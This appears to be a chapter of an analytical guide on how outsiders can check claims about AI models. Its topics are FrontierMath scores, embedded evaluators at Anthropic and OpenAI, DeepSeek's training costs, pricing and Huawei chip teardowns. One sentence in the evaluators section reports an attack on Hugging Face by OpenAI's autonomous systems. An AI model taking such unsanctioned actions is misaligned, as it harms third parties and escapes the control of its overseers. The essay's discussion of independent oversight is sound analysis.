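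Outsiders can also check what happened after someone reported a software flaw. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws that its AI models have found, and the security firm VulnCheck reviewed it critically. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers. About 4% of all these flaws had led to a fix.

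A fix is good evidence that a reported flaw was real, because maintainers have little reason to repair sound software to please Anthropic. The lack of a fix is much weaker evidence that a report was wrong, because many maintainers are volunteers and thousands of reports would overwhelm them, accurate or not. So 217 is roughly the minimum number of real flaws, and 4% is not an accuracy rate. To estimate accuracy, an independent tester could pick 100 unfixed reports at random and try to reproduce each flaw. If the tester reproduced 90, the true share would probably be within about six points of 90%. VulnCheck's count is evidence against a different claim, that thousands of discoveries have already made software much safer.

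### Testing through the public service

Most of what people want to know about a model comes without proof. To find out how well a closed model handles ordinary tasks, a tester has to buy access and run a benchmark. The tester can choose the prompt and usually the token limit, but can't see the weights or their numerical precision, and often gets only a summary of the model's reasoning. Methods for catching dishonest hosts are less useful here because most need a trusted copy of the weights, which only the developer has.

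Epoch AI's test of OpenAI's o3 illustrates what can go wrong. FrontierMath is Epoch's benchmark of several hundred original mathematics problems, the hardest of which can take a specialist days. When Epoch introduced it in November 2024, no model solved more than 2%. The next month, OpenAI announced that the unreleased o3 had solved over 25%. When o3 went on sale in April 2025, Epoch tested it and found that it solved about 10%.

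The 15-point gap is too large to be explained by chance. OpenAI probably used an earlier set of 180 problems, while Epoch used 290. The standard error is about 3.2 points for OpenAI's score and 1.8 for Epoch's, so the gap is about four times their combined standard error. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used a more powerful harness, given the model more computing time, or run it on the different set of problems.

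The model had also changed. ARC Prize, which makes the ARC-AGI puzzles, had tested o3 in December and said that the released version was a different model, with less computing power at every setting. An OpenAI employee said the company had optimised the released version for speed and practical use. OpenAI's December chart had also included a lower score, close to the one Epoch later measured, but the headlines used the higher score of 25%, which came from a model that was run at great expense and that customers couldn't buy. Both companies may well have reported their results honestly.

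Newer models have long since exceeded both scores, but the same difficulty arises whenever a company announces a result from an internal model. When OpenAI published the Navier–Stokes proof, nobody outside the company could test the same system on another problem.

Safeguards can also make a model look weaker than it is. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests and add filters that block some questions and answers. Suppose a model refuses 30% of the tasks in a computer-security test and solves 80% of the rest. If the tester counts refusals as failures, the model scores 56%. Without its safeguards, it might have solved anywhere from none to all of the refused tasks, so it would have scored between 56% and 86%. A buyer who wants to know how useful the product is should look at the score with safeguards. A government that wants to know what a thief could do with stolen weights needs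 the score without them, which it can get only if the developer provides a version with the safeguards removed. Because these readers need different scores, a tester should always report refusals separately.

### Who paid for FrontierMath

Readers of the o3 announcement probably did not know that OpenAI had paid Epoch AI to create the FrontierMath benchmark, owned the problems and had access to most of the solutions. Epoch first disclosed the funding in a revision of its paper on the day OpenAI announced the o3 score. Some of the mathematicians who had written the problems said they had not known. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, said that the contract had prevented Epoch from revealing the arrangement until around the launch of o3, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell its contributors.

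According to Besiroglu, OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems. A company can keep such a promise and still benefit from seeing the test, for instance by using it to choose between versions of a model or to decide which kinds of mathematics to work on.

Epoch later published details of who could see what, and set aside about 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI could not see. When OpenAI paid for another 50 very difficult problems, Epoch held back 20 of them. If a model did much better on the problems whose solutions OpenAI had, that would suggest the access had helped. But the check is crude. For a model that scores around 25%, the difference between its scores on 50 held-back problems and about 240 others has a standard error of nearly 7 points, so an advantage of less than about 13 points would be hard to distinguish from luck. In 2026 Epoch also started a collection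 of unsolved research problems for which a program can check any proposed answer, so there are no solutions for a sponsor to see.

The episode is evidence for both sides of the argument about funding. Epoch agreed to a contract that kept a sponsor's role secret from its contributors, but a few months later it published a score for that sponsor's new model that was less than half what the sponsor had advertised.

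### Evaluators inside the companies

Some questions about a closed model can be answered only from inside the company. OpenAI has let outside organisations test early versions of its models since GPT-4. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests just before release come too late, because companies use their strongest models internally long before they sell them. Apollo, which studies whether AI models secretly work against their developers, gives the example of an attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's autonomous systems. The problem arose well before outsiders would normally have tested the model.

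METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, had already tried a broader arrangement. In early 2026 several developers gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. According to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR wrote a private report for each developer, and each developer decided which non-public information METR could disclose.

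In October Anthropic went further, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR staff would get employee-like access to its systems. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the six employees also received company equipment and a place to work. Anthropic can require METR to redact sensitive information but cannot veto a report.

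The first results showed how much this kind of access can reveal. In August, Anthropic had said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this statement with what METR found in the private version of the same report. Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought it plausible that the true figure was higher than two, but considered its estimate more likely too high than too low. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". Anthropic's public statement was accurate, but readers without access to the private version could not have known how close the estimate was to two.

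The public still saw very little of the evidence. METR wrote in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can't check the redacted evidence themselves, so they have to trust METR instead of Anthropic. That is an improvement, since METR has less to gain from the answer.

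OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September that evaluators would get "employee-like access" at OpenAI too. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations in November: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Their terms at OpenAI are narrower than METR's at Anthropic.

| Evaluator | What it can examine | Limits on what it can publish |
|---|---|---|
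| METR at Anthropic | Internal systems, with access similar to an employee's | Anthropic can require redactions but cannot block a report |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training data and monitoring records, over four months | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information; Apollo needs OpenAI's confirmation or its own evidence to publish what employees say |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models and selected safety tests, over six weeks | OpenAI can request redactions; no results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
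| METR at OpenAI | OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, within which METR sets its own priorities | OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Goodfire will publish findings, but works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is unusually frank about OpenAI's control over the pilot. OpenAI approves the staff who take part and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce cannot publish results about internal models, which is a serious limit because a company's strongest models are often unreleased. If Transluce found a serious problem in one of them, its full report would go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but Transluce could not tell the public. It can, however, disclose which requests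 OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

Apollo has similar rights. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms under which OpenAI cannot ask for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. If an engineer told Apollo that a monitoring system had been switched off for a week, Apollo could publish this only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo found the evidence elsewhere. But if OpenAI declined to confirm a statement, Apollo could say so.

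Companies can also influence a report through its timing. In September OpenAI published seven principles for outside assessors, and in one of them it asks for time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). A delay makes sense for a security flaw that attackers could exploit, but it could also hold back an awkward finding until after a product launch. An evaluator should therefore agree on a maximum delay in advance.

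Critics thought OpenAI had fallen well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that assessors could not read the company's internal Slack messages. She also objected that only two of the groups seemed able to talk to employees. Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation with an employee who is not on an approved list. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time.

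The argument had grown sharper by December. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI was treating the whole assignment as "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reported that OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. Apollo wants more access and OpenAI wants credit for what it has given, so each has a stake in its own account. The written agreement would probably settle most of the disagreement.

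### Does access make evaluators cautious?

An evaluator that depends on a company's goodwill may hold back criticism to avoid losing its access. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at any time, and the two organisations are too close. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that METR works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to step aside under the standards of financial auditing.

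METR's need to stay on good terms with developers is a bigger problem than money. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that it accepts no payment for its risk assessments, though companies provide access and free use of their models. In August 2026 METR reported raising commitments of about $71 million over six months, so it has enough money to fall out with a developer, but it would still lose the access. METR's list of past assessments includes three done without company involvement, all of open-weight models from DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family.

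Transluce also takes no payment from OpenAI, which covers only computing, equipment and office space. Goodfire's independence is less clear. Mowshowitz thinks its role looks a lot like contract work, and cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined, which is some evidence that it values its independence.

The best evidence that the worry is justified comes from another industry. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the private auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a two-year experiment there. Under the usual system, auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. The researchers randomly chose a group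 of factories, assigned auditors to them at random, paid the auditors from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. They later added a bonus for accuracy. Auditors in this group were about 80% less likely to pass a factory that was over the limit, and the factories then cut their pollution. Because the researchers introduced several changes together, the experiment can't show how much each one contributed.

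METR's record with Anthropic is the best evidence on the other side. In February 2026 Anthropic published a report arguing that its Claude Opus 4.6 model posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026) reviewed the report and found that it did not adequately support that conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model, and METR found the survey too small and its questions too coarse to show much about overall risk. METR also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". It published this review alongside an updated one that reflected Anthropic's planned corrections, and advised readers to use the original.

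An evaluator afraid of losing its access would hardly have published that criticism. But METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion because other evidence showed that Opus 4.6 was not capable enough, so the criticism was unlikely to delay a product or alarm a regulator. Apollo's December complaint was bolder because it came in the middle of the pilot, but it was about access and not a finding about one of OpenAI's models. Neither case shows how an evaluator would behave if it thought a profitable model was too dangerous to release and the developer disagreed.

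Disclosure is the simplest of several proposals that would make that situation easier for an evaluator. The AI Evaluator Forum has published AEF-1, a standard for the minimum conditions for independent work, and Transluce will use it to report the conditions it worked under at OpenAI. The FrontierMath episode suggests that such disclosures should cover funding and access to test questions, and should be published before the first result.

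Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) borrows from auditing in other high-stakes industries and proposes that evaluators test the developer's specific safety claims and publish the outcome. If both sides agree on the claims at the start, an evaluator that cannot confirm one has to say so, and the developer cannot easily drop an inconvenient question later. Without a right to publish negative results, an evaluator's silence could mean either that it found no problems or that the developer stopped it from speaking.

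Other proposals deal with personal and financial ties. Anthropic says its evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally, and OpenAI's rules include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. American law is stricter with financial auditors. An audit firm must replace the partner in charge of a listed company's audit every five years, and it faces limits on auditing a company whose head of finance recently worked for the firm. Such rules would be hard to apply to AI evaluation today, because few people have the skills and many of them have worked with one another.

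Even with these measures, OpenAI and Anthropic choose their evaluators and can decide not to invite them back, whereas the Gujarat researchers took that choice away from the factories.

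## Reconstructing what a model cost

An outsider can estimate part of what a model cost without seeing the developer's accounts, because training a model of known size on a known amount of text takes a predictable amount of arithmetic. DeepSeek-V3, the base model for R1, is the best example because DeepSeek published nearly every number needed for the estimate.

### From weights and tokens to the speed of a chip

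The usual rule for training compute is:

training compute ≈ 6 × active weights × training tokens

For each token, the chip multiplies every active weight by a number and adds the result to a running total, which makes two operations per weight. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more. Active weights are the ones a model uses for any single token. V3 has 671 billion weights, but most of them sit in blocks called experts, and each token passes through only a few of these. That leaves 37 billion active weights. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, so:

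6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* gives 2.664 million chip-hours for pre-training on Nvidia H800 chips, or about 9.6 billion chip-seconds. Each chip therefore averaged about 343 trillion operations a second. An H800's theoretical peak is about 989 trillion a second with 16-bit numbers, so the run achieved about 35% of peak speed, a share known as utilisation. DeepSeek did most of the heavy arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which doubles the theoretical peak, so utilisation by that measure was about 17%.

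Neither percentage looks implausibly high. Epoch AI made the same calculation in January 2025 and got 23% of the 8-bit peak, because it assumed a slower version of the H800. DeepSeek named the faster version a few months later, in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025). Epoch thought the utilisation was unspectacular and the real puzzle was why the run had been so expensive.

The chips probably spent much of their capacity passing data to one another. DeepSeek spread the experts over 64 chips, so most tokens had to travel between chips at every layer. Epoch estimated that one part of this traffic would take 11 days over the slower links in DeepSeek's cluster of 2,048 chips, and a full training run needs several such transfers. DeepSeek reduced the problem by sending each token to at most four servers and by overlapping the transfers with computation.

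An analyst who didn't know the chip-hours could still have made a fair guess. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume that pre-training on H800s achieves 15% to 35% utilisation and that a chip-hour costs $1.50 to $3 when they estimate other companies' costs. Applied to V3 using the H800's peak 8-bit speed, those assumptions give 1.3 to 3.1 million chip-hours and a cost of $2 million to $9 million. DeepSeek's figures fall within both ranges.

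### Which inputs an outsider can check

| Input | DeepSeek's figure | What an outsider can do |
|---|---|---|
| Active weights | 37 billion | Count them from the published files |
| Training tokens | 14.8 trillion | Compare with models of similar size |
| Pre-training time | 2.664 million chip-hours | Test whether the implied speed is possible |
| Price of chip time | $2 an hour | Compare with rental prices |

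The first input is the most reliable. V3's published settings show 58 layers with 256 experts each, and each expert has three grids of 2,048 by 7,168 weights. Multiplying these numbers gives about 654 billion weights, and the rest of the model adds 17 billion, for a total of about 671 billion.

Outsiders have to take the number of training tokens on trust, though Epoch judged 14.8 trillion reasonable for a model of DeepSeek-V3's size. Some people doubted the compute figure because Meta's Llama 3 70B used about twice as much compute and performed worse, but Epoch pointed out that the Llama model lacked many of V3's design improvements.

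The chip-hour figure is consistent with DeepSeek's other statements. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* reports that the cluster processed 272.8 billion tokens a day. At that rate, 14.8 trillion tokens would take 54 days, or 2.67 million chip-hours. The same paper reports utilisation of 39% to 44% of the 16-bit peak. This is higher than the simple rule's 35%, partly because it counts operations that the rule leaves out. DeepSeek wrote both papers, so their agreement is stronger evidence against careless mistakes than against deliberate understatement.

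### From chip-hours to dollars

| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3 pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| V3 training on longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| V3 post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| **V3 total** | **2,788,000** | **$5.576 million** |

DeepSeek stated that the $2 is an assumption. According to SemiAnalysis, DeepSeek mostly runs its own data centres, so the $5.576 million is what the chip time would have cost to rent, not an amount DeepSeek paid.

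*AquiLLM* (2026) found that specialist companies were charging about $2 to $3.50 an hour for an H100, while the largest cloud companies were charging about $7 to $11. The H100 computes as fast as the H800 but has faster connections to other chips. At those rates, V3's chip time would cost between $5.6 million and $31 million. A customer renting 2,048 chips for two months could probably negotiate a lower price, and prices in China in 2024 may have been different.

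DeepSeek said its total left out "prior research and ablation experiments", which covers a lot of work. (An ablation experiment removes one feature of a design to see how much it matters.) For example, in post-training, which took 5,000 chip-hours, DeepSeek taught V3 to reason using the outputs of a model from its own R1 series. The R1 it later released took 147,000 chip-hours to train, so the 5,000 can hardly include training the teacher model.

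### How the figure spread

DeepSeek published the V3 report in December 2024, but its figure for the training cost became famous only after the company released R1 the following month. Researchers were repeating it by February. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025), for example, puts the cost of training V3 at about $5.6 million and describes this as one-fiftieth of the cost of comparable models, which implies that a comparable model cost about $280 million. SemiAnalysis put the training of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the models DeepSeek compared V3 with, in the tens of millions. On that estimate V3 was still impressively cheap, at perhaps between a half and an eighteenth of the cost.

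The opposite mistake appears in *DeepResearchEval* (2026), where an AI fact-checker examined the claim that DeepSeek's V3 cost $5.6 million and 2,788 million chip-hours. The fact-checker correctly rejected the hours, which are a thousand times too high and would have kept 2,048 chips busy for about 155 years. But it also wrongly labeled the dollar figure a community estimate missing from the V3 paper, which reports it in its first table.

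### What SemiAnalysis was measuring

SemiAnalysis compared the $6 million headline figure to taking one line from a product's bill of materials and treating it as the entire cost. It estimated the cost of all the hardware available to DeepSeek and High-Flyer, the Chinese hedge fund that created DeepSeek, at about $1.6 billion for servers and $944 million for operating them. The total is more than 400 times DeepSeek's figure, but it covers hardware used for trading, research and serving customers as well as for training, while DeepSeek's figure covers only the chip time for one model's official training.

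Both figures could be right. SemiAnalysis believed that DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 chips of Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H800. Running all year, those chips would supply 438 million chip-hours, and V3's official training would use 0.6% of that. SemiAnalysis's figures also give some support to the $2 assumption. If its two sums cover four years of continuous use, they come to about $1.45 per chip-hour, or $2.90 if the chips are idle half the time.

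The evidence for the $1.6 billion is weaker than that for the $5.576 million. The estimate works out at $32,000 per chip, so it depends almost entirely on the chip count. SemiAnalysis presented that count as a belief and referred readers for details to its Accelerator Model, which it sells. It was more confident of its lower figure of over $500 million for hardware.

SemiAnalysis's business depends on readers believing it knows things about hardware that others don't, so readers have reason to want its sources. But it did correct a more dramatic rumour that all 50,000 chips were H100s, because it believed only about 10,000 were. DeepSeek wrote that policy and regulatory constraints had limited V3's training network to just over 2,000 chips, but that doesn't rule out other networks. Shipping and purchase records would be better evidence of the total number of chips.

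The cost of developing V3 lies between these two numbers. Denain and Wu, writing for Epoch AI, offer a way to guess it. The Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their spending on research computing when they sold shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Denain and Wu compared that spending with their own estimates of what the final training runs of the companies' released models had cost.

| Company | Spending on research computing | Share spent on final training runs |
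|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax (late 2024 to late 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% |

If DeepSeek's share was in the same range, developing V3 cost about $25 million to $58 million in computing. This estimate is rough because the shares cover a year of releases rather than one model, and because the MiniMax figure depends heavily on a single video model whose training might have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without that model, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%.

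### The $294,000 for R1

When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, it did not disclose how much computing the model's further training had taken. SemiAnalysis argued that DeepSeek withheld the figure because it would show that the company had more chips than people thought. Epoch AI tried to calculate the figure from DeepSeek's paper, which showed roughly how many training steps R1's reinforcement learning had taken and how long the model's answers were. The paper didn't give the number of answers per step, so Epoch used the number from earlier DeepSeek work. It arrived at 6.1 × 10²³ FLOP for the first phase and guessed that all of R1's further training cost about $1 million.

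DeepSeek later added R1's training cost to a revised version of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). An experimental version called R1-Zero took 101,000 chip-hours, creating training examples took 5,000, and R1 itself took 41,000. The total of 147,000 chip-hours comes to $294,000 at $2 per chip-hour. The R1-Zero figure is consistent with 512 chips running for 198 hours. The total leaves out earlier experiments with a smaller model on older A100 chips.

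Epoch's estimate for the first phase and DeepSeek's chip-hours cannot both be right. To perform 6.1 × 10²³ operations in 101,000 hours, each chip would have needed to run at about 85% of its 8-bit peak. Reinforcement learning usually runs chips much further below their peak than pre-training does, because the model spends most of its time generating answers one token at a time. Epoch had warned that its figure for the number of answers per step was the biggest uncertainty in the calculation, so its compute estimate was probably too high, though DeepSeek may instead have understated the hours.

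If DeepSeek's figure is accurate, SemiAnalysis drew the wrong conclusion from the company's silence. By that figure, R1's further training took only about 5% as much chip time as training V3, so disclosing it would not have revealed a hidden stock of chips.

### What the arithmetic catches and what it misses

The calculation works well for exposing impossibly low claims. Even with every chip running at its full 8-bit speed, V3's pre-training would have taken 461,000 chip-hours. If DeepSeek had claimed 300,000, anyone could have shown with simple arithmetic that the figure was false. A claim of one million would have implied that the chips ran at 46% of their peak 8-bit speed, which would be suspicious for a model of this kind but not impossible.

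This check is much worse at catching moderate understatement. If the run had taken five million chip-hours, the chips would have run at about 9% of their 8-bit peak. That is poor but possible, so DeepSeek could have reported 2.664 million without anyone outside noticing. A developer could also understate the tokens and the chip-hours by the same proportion, which would leave the implied speed unchanged. Epoch's conclusion that there was "no evidence they are underreporting costs" is therefore correct, but it does not confirm the figure. OpenAI had paid Epoch to build a benchmark, so if that influenced Epoch at all, it probably made Epoch less generous to DeepSeek.

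The arithmetic counts only the final run's chip-hours, so it misses other spending. DeepSeek reported that V3's training never failed badly enough to restart from an earlier point, but a developer could abandon three runs and publish the hours for the fourth. Salaries are also left out. SemiAnalysis put DeepSeek's staff at about 150, and at an average of $200,000 each they would cost $30 million a year, more than five times the V3 figure. The arithmetic also omits purchased data and answers distilled from another company's model, which can save a developer a good deal of research without appearing in its chip-hours.

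### Training-cost claims since V3

The same check works on later claims. FoxxeLabs' *DeepSeek V4's Cost Revolution* (2026), a blog post, stated that DeepSeek had reportedly trained its V4 models for about $5.2 million. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, V4 Pro has 49 billion active weights and trained on 33 trillion tokens. Those figures imply 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about three times as much as V3. At $2 per chip-hour, $5.2 million buys 2.6 million chip-hours, so H800s would have had to run three times as fast as they did for V3. At V3's speed, V4 Pro would have cost about $16 million and the smaller V4 Flash another $4 million. Newer chips would need fewer hours but cost more per hour. The blog's figure is physically possible, but it needs a better source before anyone repeats it.

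Developers don't always endorse low cost estimates. In November 2025, reports put the cost of training Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking at $4.6 million. The company's chief executive, Yang Zhilin, said this was "not an official number" and that the cost was hard to quantify because research and experiments made up a major part of it (Lv, 2025, *Moonshot AI’s CEO Says Reported USD4.6 Million Cost of Training Kimi K2*).

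A smaller project provides a cost statement that readers can check. *Human-Steered Recursive Improvement in a Month-Long Virtual Cell Research Campaign* (2026) reports that a month of biology research by AI agents cost $7,703. The paper lists 2,020 chip-hours at an assumed $2 each, the fees for each AI model, and the price of each kind of token. Some early jobs have no central log, and the paper estimates that including them would raise the chip-hours by about 6%. A reader who thinks $3 per chip-hour is more accurate can add $2,020 to the total.

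### Why prices are poor evidence of cost

A company's price per token may be well above or below its costs. In January 2025 DeepSeek charged $2.20 per million output tokens for R1 and OpenAI charged $60 for o1, a model of similar ability. Epoch AI thought most of this difference came from OpenAI's large profit margin and DeepSeek's very thin one. SemiAnalysis also believed DeepSeek was selling at cost to win customers.

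Prices in 2026 moved too quickly to have followed costs. Axios reported in *DeepSeek's new bargain model accelerates AI's race to zero* (2026) that OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% three weeks after launching it. DeepSeek charged $3.48 per million output tokens for V4 Pro in the spring and about 87 cents in July. By November it was charging $3.96 at busy times and half that at other times. The cost of running V4 Pro is unlikely to have fallen by three-quarters and then more than quadrupled.

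DeepSeek can also afford to subsidise its prices. The Next Web's *DeepSeek’s V4-Flash is the cheapest well-known AI model to run* reported that the company had raised more than $7 billion from outside investors. Outsiders can partly check whether an open-weight model's price is subsidised, because other companies can host the same weights. If several of them charge a similar price for months and stay in business, the price probably covers the cost of running the model.

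### Cost per solved task

The price per token takes no account of failed attempts, which customers still pay for. A better measure is:

cost per solved task = average cost of an attempt ÷ share of attempts that succeed

A model that costs 10 cents per attempt and succeeds half the time costs 20 cents per solved task. One that costs 15 cents per attempt and succeeds 90% of the time costs about 17 cents per solved task, so it is the better buy even though each attempt costs more.

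CAISI used a version of this measure to compare V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, the only American model left after it excluded those that did significantly worse than V4 Pro on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token. GPT-5.4 mini scored 749 on CAISI's combined scale of ability, close to V4 Pro's 800. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of the seven benchmarks, and its cost ranged from 53% less to 41% more than GPT-5.4 mini's.

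The results varied because neither model had the lower price for every kind of token.

| Price per million tokens | V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| New input | $1.74 | $0.75 |
| Input the service has recently processed | $0.0145 | $0.075 |
| Output | $3.48 | $4.50 |

Suppose both models use the same number of tokens. Reading 200,000 tokens of new documents and writing a 10,000-token answer would cost 38 cents with V4 Pro and 20 cents with GPT-5.4 mini. But an agent working on a long programming task rereads its earlier work at every step. If it rereads five million tokens in total, reads 50,000 new ones and writes 50,000, the task would cost 33 cents with V4 Pro and 64 cents with GPT-5.4 mini.

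CAISI's choice of reference model mattered even more. The Decoder listed output prices per million tokens of $30 for GPT-5.5, $25 for Opus 4.6 and $3.48 for V4 Pro. V4 Pro would almost certainly have looked far cheaper than either American model, but CAISI's price filter excluded models that expensive. The filter makes sense for a buyer who wants to know whether any American model offers similar ability at a similar price. It also gives American companies their best chance of winning, so the comparison can't show how Chinese and American prices compare in general. V4 Pro's win on five of seven tests is more convincing because it was compared with the toughest American competitor on price.

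CAISI counted only the tasks that both models solved, so that it compared costs for the same work, but this left out the hardest tasks and the cost of failed attempts. It also excluded two of its nine benchmarks: PortBench, because its method could not yet handle the scoring, and ARC-AGI-2, because GPT-5.4 mini's run had technical problems.

The result also went out of date quickly. If DeepSeek's later 75% discount applied equally to all tokens, V4 Pro would have been 65% to 88% cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini across the seven tests. In September 2025 CAISI had found that one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best. NIST announced that finding under the heading that DeepSeek's models "cost more to use". Both findings may have been accurate when CAISI published them, but neither is lasting evidence about the two countries' costs.

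Other testers get different rankings by using different tasks. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in July that its standard tests cost an average of 4 cents per task with V4 Pro, 94 cents with Moonshot's Kimi K3 and $1.80 with Anthropic's Opus 4.8. Four days later, the company's *Kimi K3* (2026) reported that K3 cost more to run than Opus 4.8 on a harder test of office work.

Reporters can also mistake the cost of one task for the cost of a whole test suite. The Next Web wrote that V4 Flash completed Artificial Analysis's entire set of tests for about three cents. According to Willison's description of the company's chart, 2.8 cents was the average cost of a single task. The reporter could have caught the mistake by checking the price list. At 28 cents per million output tokens, three cents buys at most about 107,000 tokens of output, which is enough for one long task but far too little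 for a whole suite of benchmarks.

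## Finding out which chips trained a model

DeepSeek named the Nvidia chips it used to train V3 and R1, but when it released V4 in April 2026, it did not say which chips had trained it. This matters to the American and Chinese governments because training on Huawei's Ascend chips would suggest that China can manage without American hardware. If DeepSeek used Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which need an American licence for export to China, that would suggest chips are getting past the export controls.

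### Opening a chip

A teardown can show who made a chip's parts. A laboratory buys the chip and X-rays the sealed package to count the pieces of silicon, called dies, inside. Technicians remove the casing with heat or acid and read any markings on the dies. They then polish away the circuitry layer by layer, photographing each layer, and measure the transistors and wires under an electron microscope. Every factory process produces its own dimensions and structures, so engineers can identify the maker by comparing the images with those of chips of known origin.

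TechInsights (2025), a Canadian company that sells chip analyses, announced in August 2025 that it had examined Huawei's Ascend 910C. It found that Taiwan's TSMC had made the dies in several samples, according to Bloomberg Government's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025). The memory was an older type from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix.

Huawei designed the 910C in China, but a model trained on such chips would still depend on foreign factories. Particle.news' *Teardowns Find TSMC and Samsung Parts in Huawei AI Chips* reports that the Korean companies say they stopped selling to Huawei after the 2020 export controls. Analysts believe Huawei got the TSMC dies through an intermediary, Sophgo, before sanctions closed that route.

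A few samples can't show that every 910C has foreign dies. The Chinese manufacturer SMIC also produces the chip, according to Notebookcheck's *TSMC die and Samsung memory confirmed in Huawei 910C*. If half of all 910Cs had SMIC dies, three picked at random would all have TSMC dies one time in eight. Chips bought together may also come from the same batch. TechInsights gains from striking findings, but any well-equipped laboratory could buy a 910C and check.

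### How many chips Huawei can make

Estimates of Huawei's output differ mainly in what they count. A 910C contains two dies, so counting dies as finished chips doubles the total. Some figures describe a stockpile and others a year's production.

| Source of the figure | Estimate | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department official, June 2025 | At most 200,000 | Ascend chips Huawei could make in 2025 |
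| CSIS, an American think tank | Over 2 million | TSMC dies in Huawei's possession |
| Other analysts | Nearly 3 million | TSMC dies stockpiled through Sophgo |
| Bloomberg, on Huawei's plans | 600,000 | 910C chips in 2026 |
| Bloomberg, on Huawei's plans | Up to 1.6 million | Dies for all Ascend chips in 2026 |

According to TrendForce, CSIS calculated that its 2 million dies would be enough for a million 910Cs. CSIS also heard from the industry that about 75% of 910Cs made it through packaging, the step that joins the dies and memory. If the rest were faulty, 2 million dies would yield about 750,000 working chips, and 3 million would yield about 1.1 million.

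Bloomberg's figure of 600,000 910Cs would be double Huawei's earlier output, which implies that Huawei made about 300,000 in 2025. That is 50% more than the Commerce Department's maximum. Jeffrey Kessler, the official who gave Congress that maximum, didn't break it down, so outsiders can't tell whether he counted chips assembled from stockpiled TSMC dies. Memory could also explain the difference, because each 910C needs eight stacks of it, however many dies Huawei has. TrendForce reported that Huawei had stockpiled enough memory for more than a year of production.

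The reported targets for 2026 are also inconsistent. Making 600,000 910Cs would use 1.2 million of the 1.6 million dies, leaving 400,000 for everything else. But domain-b's *DeepSeek V4 puts Huawei Ascend 950PR at center of China’s AI race* gives a target of about 750,000 chips in the newer Ascend 950 series. Huawei may have changed its plans between the two reports, so adding the targets together isn't reliable.

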